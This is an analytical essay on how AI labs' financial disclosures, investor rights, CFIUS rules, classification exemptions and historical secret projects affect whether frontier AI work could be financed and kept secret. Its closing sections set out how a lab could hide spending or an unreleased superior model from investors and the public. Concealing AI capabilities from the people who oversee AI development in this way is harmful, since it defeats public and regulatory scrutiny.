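Outsiders can rarely observe an investor passing one company's secrets to another, so Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015), in *Exposed*, looked for the damage this might do. They studied all 147 venture-backed US start-ups that were founded between 1986 and 2007 and tried to develop devices for minimally invasive surgery. They treated two start-ups as linked if both competed in the same type of device and the same venture fund had backed both in the previous three years. They measured innovation by the number of devices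 that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for each start-up each year, since a company can't sell such a device without approval.

In a given year, 53% of the start-ups had at least one link to a competitor. The researchers controlled for the start-up's age, region, funding, patents and type of device, among other things. They used the logarithm of the number of links, after adding 0.01 because zero has no logarithm. The estimated coefficient was −0.076, so going from no links to one multiplies the expected number of new devices by:

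> e^(−0.076 × (ln 1.01 − ln 0.01)) = 0.704

That is about 30% fewer devices, so a start-up that would otherwise have introduced one every two years would introduce one about every 2.8 years. Most of the reduction comes from the first link, and by the same formula a second link reduces the number by only about another 5%. When the researchers used the number of links instead of its logarithm, the effect was not statistically significant. They took this as a sign that the first few links matter most.

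A link was associated with 55% fewer new devices when the shared fund had taken part in more funding rounds for the competitor, but it made almost no difference when the fund had taken part in more rounds for the start-up itself. Start-ups farther from the fund's office than their competitors also did much worse than those nearer to it. Both patterns would be expected if funds passed information from companies they cared less about to their favourites.

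One would also expect this if funds simply gave their favourites more time and help. Pahnke and colleagues did not observe any information being passed on. In their interviews, an industry expert said that product designs and regulatory information leaked. The venture capitalists admitted that some funds back competitors, but all denied that their own did. In the data, 133 of the 751 funds had done so. The researchers also compared linked start-ups with similar unlinked ones, before and after they received funding. The linked ones again introduced fewer devices, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence.

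The researchers had expected funds with good reputations to be more careful, but a link to a competitor through a shared fund did more damage when that fund had a high reputation. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that a famous investor is safe.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to frontier AI. The researchers attributed the damage partly to young companies' inability to stop their investors from backing a rival. A lab choosing among dozens of funds for a $65 billion round has much more bargaining power, but it has less when dealing with a cloud company during a compute shortage. The study is therefore probably a better guide to cloud partnerships than to investments by ordinary funds. AI research may also leak more easily than surgical devices. A competitor that learns of a new device still has to build it and get it approved, but one sentence about which training method worked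 could save a rival lab months of experiments.

### Foreign money and the CFIUS test

AI labs get some of their money from abroad. OpenAI's current and expected investors include SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's state-backed MGX. Under the template, a state-backed fund would promise to use a lab's accounts only for managing its investment. But if the fund showed them to a ministry, the lab would find it very hard to discover this and even harder to sue the fund.

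The US government reviews foreign investments through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments and agencies led by the Treasury. The committee can demand changes to a deal, and the president can block it. CFIUS has always been able to review deals that give a foreigner control of a US company. A 2018 law extended its powers to some minority stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab could fall into this group because of its technology or the data it holds about its users.

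For these minority stakes, the test depends on the investor's rights and not on the size of the stake. The NVCA template lists the rights that can bring a deal before CFIUS:

- access to "material non-public technical information", which roughly means unpublished know-how about a sensitive technology or facility
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to the board
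- involvement in substantive decisions about critical technology, sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure, other than by voting shares

Accounts and budgets are not on the list. NVCA advises that a foreign investor who wants to avoid a review may have to give up access to technical information, but should still be able to get financial information about the company's performance. Because the meaning of "technical information" is unclear, NVCA suggests that some contracts say the foreign investor will receive only financial information.

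An AI lab's financial information is easy to convert into technical information. "We will spend $3 billion on compute in March" is a financial statement, but dividing the amount by $3,850 per GPU a month, the price in Anthropic's first SpaceX contract, gives a technical figure of about 780,000 GPUs.

### A 2% stake, with and without an observer

Suppose a state-backed foreign fund pays $10 billion for 2% of a private lab worth $500 billion. The lab uses the NVCA template, including its optional ban on giving foreign investors technical information.

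If the fund has no observer, it receives the accounts and next year's budget. Suppose the budget arrives in January and puts compute at $2 billion a month until June and $3 billion a month from July. At $3,850 per GPU a month, the extra $1 billion would rent about 260,000 more GPUs. The fund would know about the expansion six months ahead, but its estimate of the number of GPUs could be off by a factor of two because prices vary that much. It wouldn't know whether the new chips are for training or for customers. CFIUS would probably have no power to review the stake, since the fund has none of the listed rights.

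If the fund has a board observer, it may see a board paper explaining that most of the new chips are for a training run starting in August. The lab could withhold the paper as highly confidential, but someone would have to remember to do so before every meeting. Having an observer also allows CFIUS to review the deal, even though the fund's 2% of the votes gives it no control. For this reason, foreign investors often agree in a separate letter not to have an observer.

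| | 2% without an observer | 2% with an observer | 2% after an IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Quarterly, perhaps monthly | Quarterly, perhaps monthly | Quarterly, when the public gets them |
| Next year's budget | Yes | Yes, with the board's discussion | No |
| Board papers | No | Yes, unless the lab withholds them | Only through a Section 220 demand |
| Can CFIUS review the stake? | Probably not | Yes, if the lab's business is covered | Probably not, without special rights |

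The CFIUS test therefore protects a lab's methods and decisions more than information about its scale. That makes sense if the main worry is that a foreign state will copy the technology or influence the company, but the test does much less to stop the state from finding out how fast the lab is growing.

As the last column shows, a government that invested billions in a lab has little more right to information after an IPO than one that invested nothing. A friendly foreign fund loses access to the lab's budget, while everyone else, including hostile states, gains audited accounts and the dates of future payments for compute, as they did from Anthropic's prospectus.

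A foreign state can also invest in a lab indirectly, through an American venture fund that owns shares in it. The template treats the American fund as foreign if a foreign investor would get any of the listed rights through it. Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update* describes matching terms for the funds, which require partners to report within 15 days if a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in them. Like the template's, these terms are aimed at the rights that concern CFIUS, and they don't stop the American fund from passing a lab's accounts to a foreign partner in the ordinary course of business.

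The template cuts off all information to investors under US sanctions for as long as the sanctions last. This applies to people and companies on the sanctions lists and to countries under a general embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. Most states that can afford a stake in a frontier lab are not under these sanctions.

### American money in Chinese labs

The US government also restricts American investment abroad. Its Outbound Investment Security Program requires Americans to report some investments in Chinese companies working on advanced technologies, including AI, and prohibits others. The programme has affected ordinary venture deals, since NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* now take it into account.

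The main argument for limiting American investment in Chinese labs is that American investors bring advice, contacts and prestige as well as money. But the limits also deprive the US of financial information about Chinese labs that some foreign governments still have about American ones. An American fund with a large stake in a Chinese lab might have negotiated the same rights to accounts and budgets that foreign funds get from American labs, and could have seen how much computing power the lab expected to have the following year. Confidentiality terms would have limited whom the fund could tell, though, and the Chinese government could have stopped the lab from sharing anything important.

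## How much a company must reveal to raise money

The law and investors' contracts set the minimum a company must disclose. A company can reveal more, and it may need to if it wants a good price for its shares, but rivals can learn from whatever it reveals. Economists have modeled this trade-off since around 1980, and their models help predict when a lab would rather keep a secret and pay more for capital.

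### Why silence looks like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies may reveal nearly everything even if no law requires it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them, perhaps because buyers can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. If buyers can tell that he is holding something back, they assume the worst, so he does best to tell them everything.

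The same reasoning applies to selling shares. Suppose investors know only that a company is worth between nothing and $100 billion, with every value equally likely. If no company reveals its value, investors will pay the average, $50 billion. Companies worth more than that gain by proving it, so investors conclude that any company that doesn't is worth less than $50 billion, and they offer only $25 billion. Now companies worth between $25 billion and $50 billion also gain by proving their value. This continues until only worthless companies have no reason to reveal their value. Economists call this process unravelling.

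Unravelling depends on investors knowing that the company has information it isn't disclosing. Every company has accounts, so one that refuses to show them looks suspicious. But investors can't tell whether a lab that doesn't mention a breakthrough has had one, so they have little reason to pay less for shares in a lab that says nothing about its unreleased models.

### The threshold for disclosure

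Unravelling also depends on disclosure costing the company nothing. In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia analysed disclosure that has a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers when rivals learn from what it discloses. Even financial figures can have this cost, because they can reveal a company's efficiency, strategy and commitment to innovation, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025).

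Suppose disclosure costs every company in the example $10 billion. A company worth *t* then gets *t* − 10 if it discloses. If all companies worth less than *t* stay silent, investors pay their average value, *t* ÷ 2. The threshold is the value at which a company does equally well either way:

> *t* − 10 = *t* ÷ 2, so *t* = $20 billion

Companies worth more than $20 billion disclose, and the rest stay silent. If the cost of disclosure rises to $30 billion, the threshold rises to $60 billion, and at a cost of $50 billion or more, no company discloses. Investors still mark down silent companies, but less severely, because a silent company may be a fairly good one protecting its secrets.

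*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) explains that the threshold is also lower for more precise information, because withholding it does the company more harm. A lab should therefore be more willing to publish exact revenue figures than a vague account of promising research. *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu's slides on the model, points out that disclosure can also become less harmful over time. For example, a lab loses little by describing a training method that its rivals have since discovered.

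In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every company the same amount, so the best companies are the most likely to disclose. That assumption fits technical breakthroughs poorly, because a much better training method would also be much more useful to rivals. The lab with the best secret could therefore have the most to lose by revealing it.

### Showing part of a secret

In *Innovation and Communication* (1980), Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter considered a company that needs to sell shares to pay for a promising project. The company can't explain the project to investors without informing its competitors, but if investors don't know how promising the project is, the company has to sell its shares for less than they are worth.

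*Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) presents the longer version of the model, in which several companies race to develop an innovation. One has made progress that nobody else knows about. Investors would ignore an announcement of this progress, because a company that had made none could say the same. To convince them, the company has to show them some of its knowledge. Rivals see this knowledge too and use it to work faster, which makes the company less likely to win, so it shows only part of what it knows.

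Investors can still work out roughly how much progress a company is hiding from how much it discloses. A company with more progress is willing to disclose more, because it would lose more by selling its shares too cheaply. In equilibrium, when nobody can gain by behaving differently, each amount of disclosure corresponds to a certain amount of progress, and investors pay accordingly.

### An example with numbers

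Suppose a lab is racing for a prize worth $200 billion, and the losers get nothing. It has a 60% chance of winning if it keeps its progress secret, but investors who haven't seen the progress think its chance is 25%. It needs $20 billion from new shareholders to stay in the race.

If the lab stays silent, investors value it at 25% of $200 billion, or $50 billion, and want 40% of the shares for their money. The lab is really worth 60% of $200 billion, or $120 billion, so the 60% of the shares that the existing owners keep is worth $72 billion.

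If the lab reveals its progress, investors pay a fair price, but its chance of winning falls. If it falls to 50%, the lab is worth $100 billion. Investors get 20% of the shares, and the owners keep $80 billion, which is better than staying silent. If it falls to 40%, the owners keep only $60 billion. They do equally well either way at 46%, so the lab should prefer secrecy if disclosure would reduce its chance of winning by more than 14 percentage points. The general formula is:

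> Largest acceptable fall = (money needed ÷ prize) × (true chance ÷ investors' estimate − 1)

The amount of money the lab needs makes a big difference.

| Money needed | Shares sold if the lab stays silent | Value left to existing owners | Largest acceptable fall in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $120 billion | 0 points |
| $5 billion | 10% | $108 billion | 3.5 points |
| $20 billion | 40% | $72 billion | 14 points |
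| $40 billion | 80% | $24 billion | 28 points |

A company that can pay for its research from other profits has no financial reason to reveal anything. A lab that needs to raise more than $50 billion has to reveal something, because investors value the whole lab at less than that.

The example also shows why a weaker lab wouldn't copy a stronger one. Suppose the strong lab reveals enough to reduce its chance of winning from 60% to 50%. A lab with a 30% chance could pass for the strong one by revealing just as much, and it would get the same good price for its shares, but its chance of winning would fall to 20%. Its owners would keep 80% of a lab worth $40 billion, or $32 billion, compared with $36 billion if they stayed silent.

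A lab can do better still by choosing what to show. If test results alone convinced investors and reduced the strong lab's chance by only 5 percentage points, its owners would keep $90 billion and have no reason to reveal the training method as well.

### What companies pay for redacting their contracts

Share offerings provide a test of these models, because companies can redact some terms of the contracts they file. *Redacting proprietary information at the initial public offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) found that nearly 40% of companies did so when they went public. The study covered 2,199 US offerings between 1996 and 2011, according to Boone's (2016) summary of the same title. Companies that redacted were younger, spent more on research and faced more competition, as one would expect if they were protecting secrets from rivals.

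On average, shares in the sample rose about 21% above the offer price on the first day, so companies were selling them for much less than the market would pay. Companies that redacted information sold at a larger discount, with a first-day rise about seven percentage points higher after allowing for other influences. Their share prices were also unusually volatile for three years, probably because investors found the companies harder to value.

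If redacting its contracts forced the lab in the example to sell its $20 billion of shares at a 7% discount, it would lose about $1.4 billion. A fall of 0.7 percentage points in its chance of winning the $200 billion prize would cause the same expected loss. Redaction would therefore be worth the cost if publishing the contracts would help rivals enough to lower the lab's chance of winning by more than 0.7 points.

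Boone also reported that companies that redacted raised proportionately more money in later share sales, and that their insiders sold their own shares more slowly. Both make sense if the companies expected a better price once investors had seen their results. Their revenue grew faster than that of similar companies over the next three years, and they were more profitable.

This doesn't prove that secrecy made them successful. Companies with valuable technology have more reason to redact, and might have done well anyway. Such companies may also be harder to value for reasons unrelated to the redactions. The redacted terms were typically prices, specifications and deadlines, so the seven points are a poor guide to what a company would pay to hide a scientific breakthrough.

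Some companies withhold information for worse reasons than protecting their technology. The JOBS Act of 2012 let smaller companies disclose less when going public. *The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms* found larger first-day price rises among companies that used the law to avoid disclosing executives' pay. If companies withhold information to protect managers as often as to protect technology, investors are right to be suspicious of those that disclose less.

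### Whether rivals read each other's filings

Secrecy is worthwhile only if competitors use what a company publishes. Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2017 that he read Amazon's and Apple's annual reports when he wanted to understand those companies in depth. *Information flows among rivals and corporate investment* (Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock, 2020) matched internet addresses in the download records of EDGAR, the SEC's online database of company filings, to their owners. It identified 579 companies that had looked up other companies' filings between 2004 and 2015.

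The main sample had 252,370 observations, each counting one company's downloads of one rival's filings in one year. The median was zero and the average was about one, so companies typically downloaded none of a given rival's filings in a year. But the sample included many minor rivals, and companies downloaded more filings by industry leaders and by companies with similar products.

Companies also read more of their rivals' filings when they had more to invest in. In 2011 a budget crisis reduced US government spending, which left companies that relied on government contracts with fewer investment opportunities. Their downloads of rivals' filings fell by about 59% compared with those of other companies, which suggests that employees were not reading the filings only out of habit.

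A company that downloaded about five more of a rival's filings (one standard deviation) also had more than 50% higher odds of buying that rival the following year. Companies that read more of a rival's filings later moved their capital and research spending closer to the rival's. But they made their products less like the rival's, unless the two companies had already been quite different.

Bernard and colleagues plausibly interpret this as learning, but a company that has already decided to expand may both read more filings and spend more. The study also covers mostly large companies, and misses anyone who read the filings on another service, such as a Bloomberg terminal. It can't show how often foreign governments read them.

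The results suggest that AI labs will use their rivals' published accounts mainly to decide how much to spend. A competitor that reads in Anthropic's prospectus about its $900 billion of commitments may decide that it needs to order more chips, but it can't use the document to copy Anthropic's models.

### Where AI labs don't fit the models

A lab that sells its models can convince investors without revealing how it built them, because investors can use the products and check the revenue. If this raised their estimate of the example lab's chance of winning from 25% to 50%, the lab would get a nearly fair price without disclosing anything else, and it would give up at most 2 percentage points of its chance of winning to get a better price. A lab with a successful product therefore loses less by keeping the next one secret. A lab that used its models only internally would have no such evidence.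 It would have to show investors something else, perhaps in a private demonstration, at the risk that an investor who also backs a rival would tell the rival about it.

Even news that a technology works can help competitors. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) studies companies that announce a pending patent, which tells rivals that a technology exists but not how it works. In the paper's model, this news can deter a rival trying a different approach, since a new product might infringe the patent. But it encourages a rival doing very similar research, because that research now looks more likely to succeed. In US companies' press releases, the paper finds more of these announcements in industries where companies' research was less alike. Frontier labs do fairly similar research and rely little on patents to keep rivals out, so news of a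 breakthrough would probably make their rivals work harder.

The models also assume that the company bears all the harm from what it reveals. A US lab might lose few customers if its disclosures helped a Chinese lab, but the US government could lose part of a national lead. In the example, showing the test results reduces the lab's value by $10 billion but leaves its existing owners $18 billion better off, because new investors pay more per share. The government gets none of that gain, so it may want the lab to withhold information even when disclosure is in the lab's own interest.

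A lab might also want its rivals to know how strong it is. *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (Anton and Yao) argues that an innovator can gain by disclosing knowledge if this signals that it is a strong competitor. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a company that reveals its results halfway through a project, hoping that a rival will give up.

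In his model, each company's results have a score between 0 and 1. Suppose finishing the project costs 40% of what the best possible product would earn, and competition reduces each company's earnings by 40% if both finish. A rival that thinks the leader has given up will always continue, but if it expects competition, it will continue only if its results score at least 0.33. So if the leader shows that it is still working on the project, a rival with a score of 0.2 will quit.

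However, the rival also learns from what the leader shows. Suppose this lets it close half the gap between their scores. If the leader shows a score of 0.4, the rival rises to 0.3 and still quits, but if the leader shows 0.9, the rival rises to 0.55 and carries on. Gill found that when competition is weak and costs are moderate, a leader may reveal promising results but hide very good ones. A lab that boasts about its research may therefore still be hiding its best work.

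When finishing the race costs little compared with the prize, nothing the leader reveals will make a rival quit, so the leader does better to keep its results secret. The largest AI labs may be in a similar position, since they have already committed enormous sums and expect a huge prize, though a newcomer would be easier to deter.

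## Whether secret AI development could be privately financed

A lab that hides its best results still has to pay for them. It could ask a government to excuse it from disclosing them, or raise money from people who ask for little information. Companies and governments have paid for secret aircraft, ships and weapons in both ways, but outsiders could still see part of each project.

### Classified information in company filings

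Two SEC rules from 1968 keep classified information out of company documents. Rule 171, titled *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy* in the Code of Federal Regulations, bans it from prospectuses and any other document used to sell shares. Rule 0-6, which has almost the same wording, extends the ban to periodic reports and the documents that shareholders receive before a vote.

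To invoke these rules, a company has to show the material to the relevant US agency before filing, and then file the agency's written statement that the material is classified or that the agency is still deciding whether it is. Readers could infer from this statement alone that the company has something to hide.

An AI lab would find it hard to have its work classified without government involvement. The presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A model that a lab trained with investors' money for its own use normally meets none of these conditions, but one trained under a defence contract could. If that work were classified, the lab would have to leave the classified details out of its disclosures, though it would normally still include the project's costs in its totals.

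Listed companies must keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls, but Section 13(b)(3)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act allows the head of a national security agency to lift these duties for anyone cooperating with the agency. To do so, the agency head must issue a written directive that sets out the specific facts. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, so a five-year project would need four renewals.

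The president has to authorise such directives. In May 2006 George W. Bush assigned this role to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, in a memorandum, The White House's *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (2006). A directive would let a lab disguise payments for a secret project in its own books, but the lab would still have to file annual reports and could not lawfully mislead investors. The statute is therefore narrower than a BusinessWeek journalist suggested in Marketplace's *Negroponte given power to waive SEC rules* (2006), where he or she said that the director could now exempt companies from the Act's reporting and accounting requirements.

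The statute is broader than the SEC's rules in one respect, because it also covers unclassified information. A proposed amendment, SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), would have limited the exemption to classified information. A lab's ordinary commercial work could therefore qualify if an agency head was cooperating with the lab on a matter of national security and was willing to sign.

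### Delaying the report of a theft

A listed lab must normally report stolen model weights within four business days, but the Attorney General can delay the report if publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Under Department of Justice guidelines (2023), the delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a further 60. Any delay beyond these 120 days requires an order from the SEC. A company still waiting for the Attorney General's decision must report on time, according to Skadden's *FBI DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023).

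The department considers only whether publicizing the theft would be dangerous, however dangerous the theft itself was. Many labs would fail this test because the thief already knows about the theft. A lab would have a better case if the hackers had entered a system containing sensitive government information that publicity would expose to further attacks, or if it had learned of the theft only from a US intelligence agency, whose source a public report could reveal. But the exemption only postpones the report, and a lab can't use it to hide a model that nobody has stolen.

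### China's rules on state and commercial secrets

China gives listed companies more discretion. Under China Securities Regulatory Commission rules in force since 1 July 2025, companies are exempt from disclosing state secrets. They can also withhold commercial secrets, including core technology, if disclosure could lead to unfair competition. A company can use code names, combine figures or remove key details. If that would still expose the secret, it can omit a report on a particular event.

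A Chinese lab could omit information without a letter from a ministry if it had solid evidence that the information qualified as a state or commercial secret, reviewed the omission internally and had its chairman sign a record of it. The lab would send these records to its local regulator and stock exchange within ten days of each periodic report, so the state would learn about omissions that investors might not notice. If a commercial secret leaked or became the subject of market rumours, the lab would have to disclose it promptly, but the rules don't require this for state secrets.

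The regulator said in an explanatory note that it suspected some companies of abusing the exemptions, and that others had used their secret work as advertising, which the new rules forbid. The rules don't cover private labs such as DeepSeek or companies listed only outside mainland China, such as Alibaba.

### A secret aircraft in Lockheed's accounts

On 22 July 2025, the American weapons maker Lockheed Martin (2025) reported a $950 million reach-forward loss on a classified programme in its aeronautics division. Lockheed expected the rest of the contract to cost more than the customer would pay, and had to record the whole shortfall immediately. The division reported an operating loss of $98 million for the quarter, when it would otherwise have made a profit of about $850 million.

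Lockheed Martin never named the aircraft, but outsiders could learn a lot about the project. In January, the company said that the programme had a fixed-price contract for an initial phase, that it involved "highly complex design and systems integration", and that the costs of reaching the next milestones had risen (Breaking Defense, 2025). In July it reported problems with design, integration and testing, so the project had probably reached the testing stage. Jim Taiclet, Lockheed's chief executive, called it a "game-changing capability" for American and international customers (Breaking Defense, *Lockheed records $1.6B in losses*, 2025). A foreign intelligence service could infer from this that US allies were involved.

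Investors had to rely on the managers' word, because what the aircraft did and how many years the fixed-price part of the contract had left were both classified. In February the finance chief, Jay Malave, had told them that the risk of further losses was "pretty well contained", Trimble reports in *Risks ‘Contained’ On Future Losses By Secret Lockheed Program*. Lockheed announced the $950 million loss five months later, and its shares had fallen about 8.5% by midday.

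Even the size of the previous loss is unclear. Trimble put it at $410 million for the last quarter of 2024, but Breaking Defense put it at $555 million, which may be the total for the whole year.

Shareholders sued Lockheed six days after the July announcement, claiming that it had made false statements about its classified programmes, according to the company's *Legal Proceedings, Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Lockheed doesn't expect the case to have a material effect on its finances. A lab with a classified project could still face a similar lawsuit, because the SEC's rules let a company omit classified facts but not falsely reassure investors about them.

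Investors noticed the programme because it was losing money. If it had been modestly profitable, the division's totals would have hidden its results. A secret AI project that stayed within its budget would be similarly hard to notice.

### A spy ship disguised as a mining venture

In the early 1970s the CIA built a ship, the Glomar Explorer, to lift a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The ship was too large to hide, so the CIA disguised its purpose. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project Azorian*, the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pretend that he owned the ship and would use it to mine manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the seabed. Hughes's company was privately owned and had no shareholders to ask questions. Marine Technology Magazine (2025) explained that he could plausibly have paid for the ship himself and was known for secrecy and odd investments.

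Outsiders misunderstood the ship's purpose. Time's *Squeezing More Out of the Seas* reported that it weighed 36,000 tons and cost $100 million, and concluded that Hughes seemed to be ahead of about 100 companies working on seabed mining. Some of the people building the ship were deceived too. Chuck Cannon, who worked on the hull's design, had been told that the ship was for mining, according to Randy Milgrom's *Submerged* (2020).

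The CIA's cover story of a Hughes investment in seabed mining worked because other companies were making similar plans. The historian quoted by Norwegian SciTech News (2024) thinks the CIA took advantage of an industry that already looked increasingly feasible, since companies such as the copper producer Kennecott had been exploring it for years. Others sometimes say that Hughes's apparent investment made the industry look viable.

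The project stayed secret through the first attempt to lift the submarine, in the summer of 1974, but the Los Angeles Times broke the story in February 1975, according to FAS's *Project Jennifer*. Although the chosen owner had no shareholders, the SEC investigated whether investors had been misled, according to a New York Times article recommended in Outside/In's *The Trojan Seahorse*.

An AI lab wouldn't need to invent a cover story for a new data centre, because so many companies are building them to serve customers that outsiders would probably assume the lab was doing the same.

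### The Manhattan Project's hidden budget

The US government spent about $2 billion developing the atomic bomb during the Second World War, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. It hid the spending under vague headings in the War Department's budget. Officials told a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, but most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. DuPont, a listed chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, so its shareholders could see no unusual profit.

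People noticed signs of the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in military spending, asked about an enormous plant in Washington state, but he dropped the matter when Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to.

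Keeping the budget secret did not protect the project's methods either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, which no budget would have contained. A state that hid its AI spending would still have to stop researchers from leaking or selling its methods.

During the Manhattan Project, the wartime government could also censor the press and ask senators to stop investigating. A listed company has no such power over its investors. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the 12 months to September 2027 is $69.8 billion, about twice the cost of the Manhattan Project.

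### Ways of paying that reveal less

Some sources of money require less disclosure than a share offering, but most of them are too small. The table compares an example of each with Anthropic's $69.8 billion. The figures show roughly how much each source can supply, though much of that money already has other uses.

| Source | Example | Amount | Compared with $69.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's own budget | Alphabet's planned capex for 2026 | about $200 billion | 2.9 times |
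| An owner's business | All the money managed by High-Flyer in early 2025 | about $8 billion | 11% |
| A few patient investors | Safe Superintelligence's fundraising to April 2025 | about $3 billion | 4% |
| Private debt | Two chip deals for Anthropic backed by Broadcom | $98 billion | 1.4 times |
| Government | The US National Intelligence Program in 2024 | $76.5 billion | 1.1 times |

A large company could hide a project most easily by reassigning chips it already owns. If Alphabet gave a secret project a third of its new chips, its capital spending wouldn't change. Its cloud business might grow more slowly, but the company could blame a shortage of capacity. Even Alphabet, though, now raises some of its money from outside investors.

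DeepSeek is the best-known lab that grew out of an owner's business. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded. When it released R1 in January 2025, it had raised nothing from outside investors, so nobody outside the group had a right to see its accounts. Outsiders disagreed widely about how many chips it had. DeepSeek could have kept its models secret too, but it let anyone download them.

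DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of the chips. That would cover about 42 minutes of Anthropic's commitments, which come to about $8 million an hour. High-Flyer couldn't have financed a lab of Anthropic's size even with all the money it managed, most of which belonged to clients.

Even an owner with a much larger fortune would have trouble keeping payments secret, because the largest fortunes are mostly shares in listed companies. Elon Musk agreed not to sell his SpaceX shares for 366 days after the prospectus, and US law requires executives to report sales of their own company's shares within two business days. An owner who sold $70 billion of shares would therefore attract a lot of attention, even if nobody knew what the money was for.

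Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded with two colleagues in 2024, relies on a few investors. It said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, though investors had no sales to judge it by. Some investors will clearly pay for secret research, but $3 billion would cover Anthropic's commitments for only 16 days.

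Lenders can supply enough money, but the two deals in the table depend on rent from Anthropic and support from Broadcom. A lab with no product would have to find a similar backer or offer the chips as collateral. Either way, an outsider would know how many chips the lab had and where they were.

A government can pay the full cost and doesn't need a return. But $69.8 billion would almost double the budget of the US intelligence programme in the table, and the government publishes that budget's total every year. It could spread the money over other budgets, as it did during the war, but it would still have to buy chips from listed companies.

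### Why the sums might defeat secrecy

One argument against secret private development is its cost. No small group of private investors has supplied anything like $69.8 billion a year, so a frontier lab has to involve many investors, lenders and suppliers. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its IPO to six listed companies (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC), an average of about $4.3 billion each. Few companies can invest that much, and a lab would need 16 such investors to cover a year's commitments.

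As more people learn a secret, it becomes likelier to leak. Suppose each person who reads a lab's confidential papers has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. With 270 readers, as in the earlier example of a small funding round, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%. With the 2,900 readers of the large round, it is much higher:

> 1 − 0.999^2,900 = 94.5%

Suppliers add to the number of people who know about a lab's work, and some suppliers have to publish what they know, as SpaceX did with the price of Anthropic's contract. Even a lab with a single owner would have to buy from such companies.

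This is a strong argument that nobody can build a frontier lab in secret with private money, but a much weaker one that a lab can't hide a single model. People can leak only what they know, and those who read budgets and contracts rarely see test results. In the 1970s, outsiders knew the size and price of Hughes's ship but thought it was for mining, when it was actually built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

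### Why investors might pay for silence

People who hold the opposite view can accept all of this, because a rival who knows what a lab spends still doesn't know which method worked or what the resulting model can do. They can also point out that investors already buy shares without learning these things, as Lockheed's shareholders do when they own part of an aircraft programme that nobody is allowed to describe to them.

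Investors also accept little control. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed, a group of large investors sent it a letter, Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asking it to change its rules. They objected to Musk's control of the board, compulsory arbitration, and a rule that shareholders need 3% of the company, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to sue on its behalf.

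The letter also warned that many buyers would soon lose their protection under Section 11, which covers only shares that an investor can trace to the registration statement. SpaceX let existing owners start selling other shares within two to three months. Once the two kinds of share were mixed, buyers could no longer prove which they had. Investors still put $75 billion into the offering.

But investors who accept weak rights will not necessarily accept ignorance. SpaceX's investors had a long prospectus with audited accounts, and Anthropic's could see that its revenue was growing quickly. Safe Superintelligence's backers accepted much greater secrecy, but they risked far less money. No private investors have yet put tens of billions of dollars into a lab that told them almost nothing.

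A lab could get around this by raising the money before it starts working in secret. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and raised $107.3 billion in November, including the private sale, The Tech Portal reported. From that total of about $239 billion, it could pay the first year's $69.8 billion for committed compute and have $169 billion left, enough for about 17 months at the later average of $116 billion a year. Even with no revenue, it could therefore pay for its committed compute until early 2029, although it would also need money for salaries and other costs. Investors who disliked the secrecy could sell their shares, but they couldn't make the company return the money.

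### A listed lab that stops releasing its best model

Suppose a listed lab finishes a model in January that is far better than any on sale, and decides to use it only for its own research. The lab is about the size of Anthropic in late 2026. Each quarter it has revenue of $17 billion and spends $10 billion on compute, and a third of that compute spending goes to serving customers. Whether outsiders notice the new model depends mainly on what the lab keeps selling.

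If the lab keeps releasing weaker models that are good enough to compete, its accounts will hardly change. Suppose it moves 5% of its compute, worth $500 million a quarter, from customers to the secret model. That would rent about 43,000 GPUs at $3,850 per GPU per month. The share of compute going to research and internal use would rise from 67% to 72%. At Anthropic, the minimum estimate of that share rose by 15 percentage points in a year, so nobody would have reason to suspect a five-point increase. If the lab took the chips from other research instead, the share wouldn't change at all.

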